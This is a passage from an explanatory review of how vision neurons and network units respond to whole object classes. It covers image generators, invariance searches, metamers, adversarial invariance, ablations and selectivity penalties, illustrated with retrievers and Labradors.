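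Tsai and Cox used a different distance measure, the angle between two images treated as lists of pixel values, and found peaks that were far from round. Starting from a unit's best image, they traced one path along which the response fell as little as possible and another along which it fell as much as possible. The response stayed high along the first path in networks with either one or two levels of processing. Along the second path, it fell quickly in two-level networks but no faster than the cosine baseline in one-level networks. Their networks had random weights and were much shallower than a ResNet50, so the distance measure may not be the only reason for the difference.

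### Texture and object generators

All the maps described so far were made with DeePSim, a generator that produces texture-like pictures, mostly without whole objects. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested whether the choice of generator affects what the search finds. They compared DeePSim with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet to make realistic pictures of objects. In each session, responses at one recording site guided two separate searches, one per generator, with the two sets of images mixed at random. After short or unstable sessions were excluded, 154 sessions from two monkeys remained.

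They counted a search as successful if it raised the firing rate significantly.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1 and V4, neurons ended with higher firing rates for texture images than for object images. In posterior IT the final rates were about equal, but texture images drew the stronger response from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object images did so from about 110 milliseconds onward.

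For one IT site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two images drew similar firing rates, and the bird's neck had a curved edge like the one on the brown surface. Wang and Ponce argue that such neurons respond to local motifs, which can occur in many different objects. The object generator may therefore succeed in IT even if neurons there don't prefer whole objects.

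To test this across sites, they estimated which part of each image best predicted the firing rate. These regions matched somewhat better between the two searches for the same site (median correlation 0.13) than between searches for different sites (0.004). The features of the final images were also slightly more similar within a site (0.414) than between sites (0.397). Both differences are statistically significant but small. They support the idea that images from the two searches for a site tend to share motifs, but some sites may respond to unrelated features, especially since many sites combined several neurons.

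In artificial networks, by contrast, the same comparison showed higher activations for the texture generator in every layer, though the gap was smaller in the final layer, where each unit stands for an object class. Wang and Ponce attribute the texture generator's advantage to the known bias of image classifiers towards texture. If they are right, a golden retriever unit in the final layer might respond more to a sheet of exaggerated golden fur than to a realistic dog, and the image that activates it most would then be a poor guide to its class.

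Texture bias may not be the only cause. DeePSim is also more flexible than BigGAN and can reconstruct arbitrary photographs more faithfully, so a search has more ways to raise the activation. Wang and Ponce reply that flexibility alone would have favoured DeePSim in every brain area, which did not happen in IT. This is a good answer for the brain, but in the networks DeePSim did better at every layer, so flexibility could explain at least part of the result there.

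#### Bells and ramps

The 2026 study also mapped the object generator's space around the final image from each search, and added two more monkeys. BigGAN builds an image from 128 numbers that mainly control the object's class and 128 that mainly control features such as pose and size. In 55 experiments, Wang and Ponce moved away from the final image along separate directions in both sets of numbers. They chose step sizes that changed the image by the same LPIPS distances in every direction.

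Where the search had strongly raised the firing rate, 52 per cent of the curves with significant tuning were bell-shaped and 12 per cent were ramps, which only rise or only fall. Where it had not, 25 per cent were bell-shaped and 36 per cent were ramps. One would expect a ramp if the measurements covered one side of a hill without reaching the top.

This may settle part of an old disagreement, since earlier studies of face-selective neurons reported responses that rise steadily. The monotonic tuning that Suzuki and Tanaka found after long training could also be one side of a hill whose peak lies beyond the shapes they tested, or it could keep rising to the limit of possible images. Both would look the same over the tested shapes.

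Even after successful searches, only 342 of 660 directions showed significant tuning. If the peaks were round, responses should fall equally in every direction, because the image changed by equal LPIPS distances in each. The peaks may be flat in many directions, which would make the neurons invariant to those image changes. But each image appeared only five to seven times, so noise may have hidden weak tuning in some directions.

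### From a round peak to a whole class

None of these experiments compared two similar classes. BigGAN has a separate class code for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including both retriever breeds, so it could be used for this comparison. A researcher could start from a realistic image of a golden retriever, change the pose numbers, then change the class numbers towards "Labrador" by an equal LPIPS distance, and see which change lowers a unit's response more. Wang and Ponce varied both sets of numbers but report the curve shapes for both together.

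Such a test would still cover only dogs that the generator can produce. Photographs also usually lie well below the peak, as the firing rates of 145 and 229 spikes a second suggest. The slopes further down may therefore matter more for real retrievers than the shape of the peak, but the local measurements of roundness do not describe those slopes.

High-level peaks are round, which makes it hard to explain how a neuron responds to a whole class. The argument here is an inference, since nobody has measured this for a class. A perfectly round peak lowers the response as much for a change of pose as for an equally large change of breed. By most measures, a photograph of a retriever on a lawn is closer to one of a Labrador on the same lawn than to one of a retriever swimming at dusk. A neuron with a single round peak centred on the first photograph would therefore respond more strongly to the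 Labrador than to the swimming retriever, so something else must make it respond to the whole class.

The unit receives the activations of the layer below, not pixels or LPIPS distances. If earlier layers have already made different poses of a retriever similar and moved Labradors away, a round peak in that layer's space could cover the class. The peak's modest departure from roundness could also help. With a ratio of 1.77, a retriever 0.5 away in the flattest direction gets the same response as an image 0.28 away in the steepest, which is slightly higher than the response to a Labrador 0.3 away in the steepest. But this helps only if the flattest direction is a change of pose and the steepest a change of breed, and we can't tell that from the ratio alone.

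A unit might also have several peaks, each for a different view of the class, like the facets that Nguyen and colleagues found. The global searches in the ResNet50 found distant images with equal activation in the high layers. Nobody sorted these images by class, so they may show other views of one kind of object or unrelated things that excite a polysemantic unit. Separate peaks would leave gaps in the unit's response, since a dog can turn through every angle between two preferred views.

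Several units with round peaks can fill those gaps together. Suppose five units prefer the same wavy coat but different poses, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale where each peak has a width σ of 1. As the dog turns from position 1 to position 3, the second unit's response falls from 1 to 0.14, but the sum of all five stays between 2.36 and 2.48. If the coat differs from the preferred one by 2σ, every response, and so the sum, is multiplied by 0.14. A later unit that adds these five round peaks would therefore have a ridge that is almost level along pose and steep along coat.

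This is the same idea as pooling over views in HMAX, and Wang and Ponce likewise attribute object recognition to ensembles of peaks. The idea requires that the peaks for different poses share a preference for the coat and are close enough to overlap. Mapping one unit at a time cannot show whether the peaks meet these conditions.

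## Very different images that a neuron treats as the same

A unit that responds to every golden retriever has to give high activations to photographs that look nothing alike. Maps of the ground around a peak rarely reach images that far apart, so researchers have also searched for them directly. Their searches differ in what they hold constant:

| Search | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
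| Diverse images | One unit's activation stays near its maximum | The images move as far as possible from one another |
| Metamers | Every activation in a layer matches those for a photograph | The image starts as noise and may end up anywhere |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | One unit's activation stays near its response to a reference image | The image moves as far as possible from the reference |

### Sets of images that all excite one unit

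*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells to illustrate the need for such searches. A simple cell's response to a small patch of blurred stripes depends on exactly where the stripes fall, while a complex cell's response hardly changes with their position. Yet activation maximisation returns a single striped patch for both. A realistic complex cell responds slightly more to one position than to the others, so the search ends there, even if the response stays above 80 per cent of the maximum at every position.

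Cadena and colleagues therefore synthesised several images at once, maximising

(sum of the activations) + α (sum of the images' log-probabilities under a model of natural images) + λ (smallest distance between any two images)

They measured distance using the activations in the layer just below the unit. Maximising the smallest distance matters because maximising the average could put half the striped patches at one position and half at the opposite one, with nothing in between. For each unit, they chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90 per cent of the maximum.

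In an early layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance between images was at least twice as large as in a search without the last term, and for some units up to 100 times as large. The increase was much smaller in a network with the same design but random weights, so training produced most of this invariance. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another required a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape's size and colour could vary widely. Units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same task, were far less invariant to the position of stripes, so a network can learn to name objects without that invariance in such early layers.

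Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, ran a similar search on neurons in mouse V1. They recorded responses to 5,100 photographs, trained a digital twin overnight to predict the neurons' responses, and synthesised 20 images for each neuron. The images differed as much as possible in their pixels, but the predicted response to each was at least 85 per cent of that to the neuron's preferred image. When the mice saw the images the next day, the measured responses averaged 75 per cent of the response to the preferred image, across 500 neurons chosen from those with especially diverse images.

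Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part required a fixed pattern, and the other accepted any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help detect object boundaries. A comparable unit in an image network might require the curve of a dog's ear in one place and accept any piece of wavy fur beside it.

As controls, they used other images at the same pixel distance from the preferred image, either changing it in random directions or choosing patches of photographs. Both kinds excited the neurons much less. The neurons therefore tolerate large changes only in certain directions, which is especially relevant to the retriever problem.

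Ding and colleagues also ran 41 million patches of photographs through the digital twins. Only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent threshold, and 37 per cent of neurons had more than 20 such patches. These patches resembled the synthesised images, so the search had found invariances that matter for natural images, but the synthesised images were more varied than the natural patches.

### Continuous families of images

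A set of 20 images doesn't include every image a neuron responds to, and blending two of them doesn't always produce another. For example, if two striped patches are identical except that their light and dark stripes are swapped, their average is plain grey, which would hardly excite a complex cell.

Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, trained a small network to generate a continuous family of images, called an invariance manifold. The network takes a pixel's position and one or two extra numbers, z, and outputs the pixel's brightness, so the whole image changes gradually as z changes. Training rewards images that strongly excite a neuron's digital twin. It also makes images similar when their z values are close and different when they are far apart. The method recovered the known invariances of simulated cells, and it found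 that selected neurons in macaque V1 were almost exactly invariant to the position of the stripes in an image.

In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) used these families to compare neurons. They learned one neuron's family, then shifted, rotated, resized and sheared it to excite a second neuron as strongly as possible. If the family excites the second neuron about as much as that neuron's own preferred image does, the second neuron has at least the same invariance. The first neuron may not have all of the second's invariance. For example, a simple cell's single striped patch excites a complex cell, but most images in the complex cell's family don't excite the simple cell.

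Among the 100 macaque V1 neurons that their model predicted best, Bashiri and colleagues found five groups, though they chose that number partly by eye. Two were the familiar simple and complex cells, and the other three preferred more complicated patterns, such as checkerboard textures. In a second model with a different design, the image families excited the neurons 89 per cent as strongly as that model's own families did. The families are therefore unlikely to depend on the details of one model, but nobody has yet shown them to the monkeys.

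They describe each family with a single number, which seems to be enough for V1. Photos of golden retrievers vary in pose, lighting, coat and setting all at once, so a retriever unit would need a family with many more dimensions.

### Metamers: matching a whole layer

In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for artificial networks and tested whether people could recognise them:

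1. Run a photograph through a network and record all the activations at one stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Use gradient descent to change its pixels until its activations at that stage nearly match those of the photograph.
4. Ask people which of 16 kinds of object the image shows.

This condition is much stricter than equal activation in one unit. If a noisy image and a photograph of a dog give exactly the same activations throughout a stage, no unit there or later can tell them apart. (Feather and colleagues avoided stages that a shortcut connection could bypass.)

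People recognised metamers from early stages of the networks, but were close to chance with those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten of the standard vision networks in the main experiments, and four networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Poor matching between the metamers' activations and those of the original images is unlikely to explain the results, since the two usually correlated almost perfectly and the remaining mismatch didn't predict which metamers people could recognise.

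Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has many invariances of its own that its task does not require. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Metamers made to match several networks at once could look natural and recognisable even when they came from late layers, presumably because the networks share few invariances beyond those the task needs.

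Robust training also made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, although those from late stages remained harder to recognise than photographs. But recognisable metamers are weak evidence of good invariance, because a network that copied its input pixels would produce perfectly recognisable metamers with no invariance.

### Stretching an image while keeping one response

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches for the most different image that still excites a chosen unit. Let x* be a reference image, u(x) the unit's activation for an image x, and a(x) the activations in an earlier layer (or simply the pixels). The search, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, tries to make both of these quantities as small as possible:

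- stretch: −‖a(x) − a(x*)‖
- squeeze: |u(x) − u(x*)|

The double bars mean the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The minus sign makes the search increase that distance. The two aims often conflict, so the procedure ranks images without adding the two quantities together:

1. Start from 50 random latent codes and turn them into images with a generator.
2. Measure the stretch and the squeeze for each image.
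3. Rank one image above another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. If neither image wins, prefer the one whose activation is closer to the reference.
4. Have an evolutionary algorithm propose new codes based on the best 30 per cent.
5. Repeat for up to 500 rounds, or until 90 per cent of the images excite the unit at least as much as the best of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

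The procedure needs no gradient, so it could in principle work on living neurons. In simulations, the search produced similar images even when it could measure only 100 units of the stretched layer.

Reversing the two aims produces adversarial images, which stay close to the reference but change the unit's activation as much as possible. The main experiment ran both searches on 77 readout units of a robust ResNet50, with each unit's preferred image as the reference:

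| Aim | Mean pixel distance from the reference | Mean drop in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the response | 271 | 34% |
| Abolish the response | 72 | 111% |

A drop of more than 100 per cent means the readout score became negative. The images were 224 pixels square with values from 0 to 1, so the greatest possible distance, between a black image and a white one, is 388. Two photographs of the same ImageNet class were on average about 143 apart. The stretched images were also further from the reference than shifted, rotated or rescaled copies, but they lowered the response much less than the most extreme of those copies.

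A drop of 34 per cent means the units' responses were not strictly invariant, but they remained strong. A preferred image usually excites a unit far more than any photograph does, and even in the searches that ran out of rounds, the final images averaged 85 per cent of the response to the best photograph.

The kind of change depended on which layer the search stretched. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, and stretching a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour. Stretching a late layer produced different viewpoints or several copies of the object. These descriptions are approximate, but a simple classifier identified the stretched layer from the image more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

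For the "chickadee" unit, the study also made 500 images per layer and estimated that they varied in 10 to 30 independent ways, using a method that allows for curved families. The estimate was highest when the search stretched the middle layer. This result comes from only one unit, but it fits the expectation that one number can't describe what a readout unit tolerates.

### Whether anyone else recognises the images

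If a stretched image still excites the "cup" unit but people no longer see a cup, the unit tolerates too much. The study tested this with photographs from 12 ImageNet classes as references. Twenty-five people saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose among the 12 classes. Six standard and six robust networks did the same task. Their average accuracy, where guessing would give 8 per cent, was:

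| Stretched images made for | Layer stretched | Standard networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Middle | 48% | 26% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Late | 78% | 64% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Middle | 72% | 86% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Late | 72% | 89% |

People recognised the robust network's images better overall, but their accuracy fell as the search stretched deeper layers. With the standard network's images, they did best when the search stretched the late layer. The advantage of robust training is therefore large for changes in the pixels and smaller for changes in late layers. The networks' accuracy only partly matched people's decline on the robust network's images, because it fell between the pixels and the middle layer but not after that.

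In the same study, standard networks recognised 31 per cent of a standard ResNet50's late-layer metamers, compared with 78 per cent of its late-layer stretched images. The search for metamers matches the late layer's activations, while the search for stretched images drives them apart.

The metamers may also have matched their originals only loosely. In the standard network's late layer, the average distance between a metamer and its original was 357, not much less than the 385 between two photographs of the same class. In the robust network, these distances were 8 and 239. Part of the difference between the two networks' metamers could therefore come from how well the search for metamers worked.

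Neither test requires telling similar classes apart. The 12 classes included a goldfish, a grand piano, a minibus and a football, and the only dog was a Staffordshire bull terrier, so anyone who could see that an image showed a dog could answer correctly. If a retriever unit's stretched images all looked like Labradors, this test would not reveal it.

### Too sensitive and too invariant at once

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report that deep networks have two faults. The networks are adversarially sensitive, meaning that a small change to an image can alter their output even though the true class stays the same. They are also excessively invariant, which means that some changes to the true class don't affect their output. The researchers could change the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet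 photograph without changing the hidden activations.

One unit can have both faults. Suppose a unit computes max(0, W + 40p), where W is the amount of wavy hair and p is the strength of a speckle too faint for people to see:

| Image | W | p | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Same photograph with faint speckle | 8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Shaggy rug | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The unit's large weight on the speckle makes it too sensitive, and its lack of weight on dogs' heads makes it too invariant. Setting the speckle's weight to zero would fix only the excess sensitivity.

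Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the cross-entropy loss. This may be because once wavy hair alone gives the right answer with high confidence on the training photographs, the errors are tiny, and the corrections described earlier do little to make the network use the head as well. Photographs of Labradors reduce this problem only where wavy hair fails to separate them from retrievers.

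Training a network to ignore small pixel changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the true class. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found this in networks trained to resist all pixel changes up to a fixed size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, fooled even networks with proven robustness. They made small changes that altered the class according to human labellers, but the proof guaranteed that the networks would give the same answer as before.

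The four-pixel dogs from the start of the report show how this can happen. The retriever strip, 200, 200, 30, 30, was only 20 away from the Labrador strip, so a network trained to answer "retriever" for every strip within 25 of the retriever strip must also call the Labrador a retriever. A radius below 20 would exclude the Labrador, but dimming the lamp by a tenth moves the retriever strip by 46, so no radius can include this harmless change and exclude the change of breed. The network has to take into account the direction of a change as well as its size.

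This conflict is less likely to affect the robust ResNet50 in the Stretch-and-Squeeze study. Its training covered pixel changes of up to 3, whereas photographs of the same class are about 143 apart. A change that small probably can't turn a retriever photograph into a realistic Labrador.

Robust training can increase excessive invariance and also make metamers more recognisable. These findings are compatible because they concern different regions of image space. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that alter its class, while metamers start from noise and can end up very far from the original photograph. Robust training could remove strange invariances far from an image and still create a harmful one close to it.

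Feather and colleagues found other evidence that resistance to small changes and sensible invariance are separate properties. Among 25 robust networks, those that resisted adversarial changes better did not have metamers that were significantly easier for people to recognise. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. Adversarial tests check whether a network responds the same way to images that look the same to people, whereas metamer tests check whether people can recognise images that the network treats as the same.

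### Large changes and real retrievers

Stretch-and-Squeeze finds some very different images that a unit responds to. Responding to a whole class is much harder, because the unit has to respond to nearly all images of real members of the class.

Even a single weighted sum of pixels gives the same total for many very different images. A unit matched to one particular retriever photograph would probably also respond equally to very different images, while not responding to a retriever swimming at dusk. The generator makes the test somewhat stricter by excluding most meaningless images, but it doesn't restrict the search to retrievers.

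When the references were photographs and the search stretched the pixels, the final images were about 281 from the references, roughly twice the distance between photographs of the same class. Most of that change was in brightness and contrast. A photograph of a retriever from behind might be only 143 from the reference and still get no response, because it differs in a direction the unit is sensitive to.

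### A test at matched distances

A fair comparison would hold the size of the change constant and vary its kind. For a proposed retriever unit, it could run as follows:

1. Choose a golden retriever photograph that excites the unit well, as the reference.
2. Pair each of many other retriever photographs with a Labrador photograph at nearly the same distance from the reference.
3. Divide the unit's response to each photograph by its response to the reference.
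4. Use Stretch-and-Squeeze to find an image at the same distance that keeps the response as high as possible.
5. Make a control image by moving the same distance in a random direction, as Ding and colleagues did.
6. Repeat with many references in different poses and settings.

The three imaginary units from the first section might give these shares of the reference response:

| Unit responds to | Other retrievers | Labradors | Stretched images |
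|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One particular photograph | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Retrievers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

We can tell the units apart by their responses to the real dogs, but not by their responses to the stretched images. As in the earlier test of a preferred image, the weakest responses to retrievers and the strongest responses to Labradors matter, not just the averages.

The result depends on how distance between the photographs is measured. Pixel distance mostly reflects background and lighting. If the photographs are matched by distance in the layer just below the unit, a higher response to retrievers would show that the unit gives more weight to the directions that separate the breeds. If they are matched only by pixels, earlier layers might already have done most of the separating.

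Even when the distances are matched, the dogs' poses and backgrounds can differ. Computer-generated dogs could be matched on these too. In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) synthesised preferred stimuli for model V4 neurons as three-dimensional objects, which they could turn or light from another side. Their example neuron tolerated moderate turns but responded strongly only under certain lighting. With three-dimensional models of both breeds, researchers could turn a retriever by a known angle, or replace it with a Labrador in the same pose, and compare how much each change affects a unit's response.

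People could then label the stretched images, with "golden retriever" and "Labrador" among the choices. If they called an image a Labrador but it excited the unit as much as the reference does, that would be direct evidence of excessive invariance between the two breeds. Adversarial images that people still call golden retrievers, but that the unit does not respond to, would show that it is too sensitive to other changes.

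## Whether networks need class-selective neurons

A hidden unit that responds only to golden retrievers may make no difference to the network's answers, for instance if its outgoing weights are all close to zero. Even if it does make a difference, a network trained in another way might recognise retrievers just as well without any such unit. People often run these claims together, but each needs its own evidence:

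| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Class-selective units exist | Their responses to many classes, including similar ones |
| They matter to the output | A change in the output when someone alters the units in a trained network |
| The network could not do without them | Worse results from networks that training has kept from developing such units |

The dispute is about hidden units, because the training labels make readout units class-selective.

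### Deleting units one at a time

Researchers delete, or "ablate", a unit by setting its activation to zero for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues did this in three trained networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured how much each deletion raised the loss on test images and compared that increase with the unit's class selectivity index.

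Selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by deleting it was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 network the more selective units mattered less. Mixing layers could produce a negative correlation by itself, because units in early layers were less selective and deleting them did more damage. But when Morcos and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones.

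Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which generalised poorly depended more on single units. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as more units were deleted. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised worst also lost accuracy faster than the five that generalised best. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them through their preferred images might mislead.

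The experiment is good evidence that a high selectivity index doesn't make a unit important to average performance. But averaging over all classes can hide a severe drop in performance on one of them, and deleting one unit at a time can miss the importance of units that can substitute for each other.

#### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene and deleted a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Deleting another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

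For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting that unit alone lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, almost any damage may badly affect at least one of them, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the resulting values to zero, and reversed the rotation. Deleting a random direction in this way harmed the worst-hit class less than deleting a unit did, which supports the claim that single units specialise.

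Selectivity also helped to predict which class deleting a unit would damage most. Given a unit's selectivity for each of 365 classes, a simple classifier correctly identified the worst-hit class for 38 per cent of units in networks it had not been trained on. The two studies are compatible because deleting more selective units does less damage overall but more damage to particular classes.

The bed unit is selective for a feature that several classes share. It can help separate bedrooms from waterfalls, but there is no sign that it separates bedrooms from youth hostels. Similarly, deleting a unit for dogs' heads might lower accuracy for golden retrievers and Labradors without showing how the network tells the two breeds apart. To learn that, we would need to know which wrong answers replaced the right ones.

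#### Units that back each other up

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a golden retriever a score of 10 for golden retriever and 5 for Labrador, and two hidden units that respond to wavy coats each contribute 4 of the 10. Deleting either unit leaves 6, which still beats Labrador's 5, but deleting both leaves 2, and the network misclassifies the photograph as a Labrador. Someone who deleted only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

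Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some features were represented in several units. Some units mattered to most classes, some to only a few, and some to none. Even after losing about 80 per cent of the filters in its most important layers, the network could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original performance.

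Deleting several units together avoids part of the problem. For each class, Zhou and colleagues deleted units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. The first five deletions lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and the first ten by more than 40, whereas deleting randomly chosen units made almost no difference. These figures are close to the worst case, because the units were chosen for the damage their removal caused, but they show that a class can depend heavily on a small group of units in a trained network.

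### Training against selectivity

Deletion cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned its weights with those units present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = L − α μ_SI

Here L is the cross-entropy and μ_SI is the class selectivity index of the hidden units, averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

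These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| α | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.12 | About the same as with no added term |
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| +5.0 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points, and the network could lose two thirds of its selectivity without losing accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty never improved accuracy, but it could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength that Leavitt and Morcos tried, probably because the reward pushes each unit towards a single class and away from features, such as fur, that a hundred classes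 can share.

This is much better evidence about whether networks need selective units than deleting units is, because the penalty acts on every hidden convolutional unit at once, so redundant units cannot mask the effect. It does not show that selective units are unused in ordinary networks, which may still depend on them even though a network trained under the penalty can find another solution.

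#### What a low index leaves in place

The network could compensate by spreading the selectivity over several units, so that no single unit has a high index but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the weighted sum with the highest index. On average across layers, that maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved all its selectivity into combinations of units. But the maximum stayed about the same, whatever the penalty, in the last two convolutional layers, which are near the output, where class distinctions matter most.

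The index is also a poor measure of how well a unit separates similar classes. A unit might have a mean activation of 1.0 for golden retrievers, 0.6 for Labradors and about 0.8 for everything else. Its index is then 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, which would be typical of the heavily penalised network in the table. But the unit responds considerably more to golden retrievers than to Labradors, and if its responses vary little within each breed, it separates the two well.

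A network can lower the index without losing any information. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1.0 for retrievers and 0.1 for all other classes, which gives an index of 0.82. If the unit's total never goes below zero, raising its bias by 2 changes the means to 3.0 and 2.1 and the index to 0.18, and the next layer can cancel the extra 2 with its own biases. Leavitt and Morcos found that penalised networks differed from ordinary ones by more than shifts and linear mixing. But where a unit's total does go below zero, raising the bias also stops the ReLU from cutting it off, which would show up as a real difference in their comparison. It is unknown how much of the fall in the index came from raising biases.

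So networks can classify well when their hidden units have a low class selectivity index. This doesn't show that they can classify well when no hidden unit distinguishes golden retrievers from Labradors, because the penalty never directly discouraged units from making that distinction.

### Selective units early and late

Ranadive and colleagues combined the two methods. Their penalty harmed ResNet-50 only when it suppressed the burst of class selectivity in the first epoch. That penalty (α = −20) was far stronger than those that Leavitt and Morcos had found harmful. When Ranadive's team removed it after the first few epochs, the network recovered over more than 20 further epochs. A mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference even when applied from the start.

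They also deleted units, most selective first, at different points in training. In most of the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later on. They conclude that the selective units that remain there after training are left over from an early stage when they were useful. This is a good explanation of why a network would have units it no longer seems to need. But selective units were not especially important even in the first epochs, because deleting random units from those layers did more damage at every epoch.

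In the last block of layers, by contrast, deleting the most selective units did more damage throughout training than deleting random ones. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later layers of the same type of network, but they deleted one unit at a time. Redundancy could explain the difference, since deleting many selective units together also removes their backups. Ranadive and colleagues did not penalise selectivity in the last block, so their experiment does not show whether the network could learn to do without selective units there.

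### Units for individual faces

Human faces are a good test of fine distinctions because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces. They showed it ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and called a unit identity-selective if its mean response differed significantly between people. Some of these units responded especially strongly to one person and others to several.

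They then trained a separate classifier to name the people from the activations in each layer. It succeeded with identity-selective units and failed with the rest, even when the two groups were equally large. This result follows partly from how the units were sorted, because a unit counted as non-selective only if its responses showed no clear difference between the people. But it is harder for the sorting to explain why the same identity-selective units also distinguished 50 people whom the researchers had not used to choose them, and still worked for cartoon versions of the original faces.

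Deleting identity-selective units impaired recognition, but not dramatically:

| Units deleted | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|
| All single-person units | About the same as deleting a random 10% of all units |
| All multiple-person units | Little change |
| Both kinds | About the same as deleting a random 30% of all units |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds can substitute for each other, which is another case of redundancy. The deletions show that identity-selective units matter, but showing that they matter more than other units would require comparing each deletion with the removal of the same number of other units from the same layers.

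Wang and colleagues' findings are compatible with the low-selectivity networks of Leavitt and Morcos. Wang and colleagues count a unit as selective if its responses differ reliably between people, and a unit can meet that criterion with a selectivity index close to zero. Some of their units would also fail the retriever test. In two late layers, about a quarter and a third of the multiple-person units, respectively, responded to people whose faces the network represented as similar. Such a unit helps narrow down who is in the picture, but other units are needed to identify the person.

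### Do fine distinctions depend more on selective units?

It seems plausible that networks need class-selective neurons. Fur, legs, wheels and windows all help to separate a dog from a lorry, so losing one feature hardly matters. Far fewer features separate a golden retriever from a Labrador, and a network that loses its unit for wavy coats may have little else to distinguish them by.

It is hard to test whether networks need class-selective neurons to tell similar classes apart, because almost any damage to a network impairs fine distinctions first. Suppose a photograph scores 5 for golden retriever, 4 for Labrador and 0 for lorry. Deleting a unit that adds 2 to the golden retriever score alone changes the answer to Labrador rather than lorry, whether the unit responds to coats, to dogs in general or to lawns. A fair test would compare selective and unselective units that contribute equally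 to the score, and count how often deleting each kind makes the network confuse the two breeds.

None of the studies above made that comparison, and their results point in different directions. Units that respond to faces and beds matter for recognizing particular people and rooms. However, a moderate penalty on selectivity helped with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet but not with the ten of CIFAR-10. This is only weak evidence against the idea that tasks with more classes need selective units more, because the networks and images also differed. Fine distinctions probably depend on fewer units than coarse ones do, but those units need not respond to only one class.

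### Units that recur across networks

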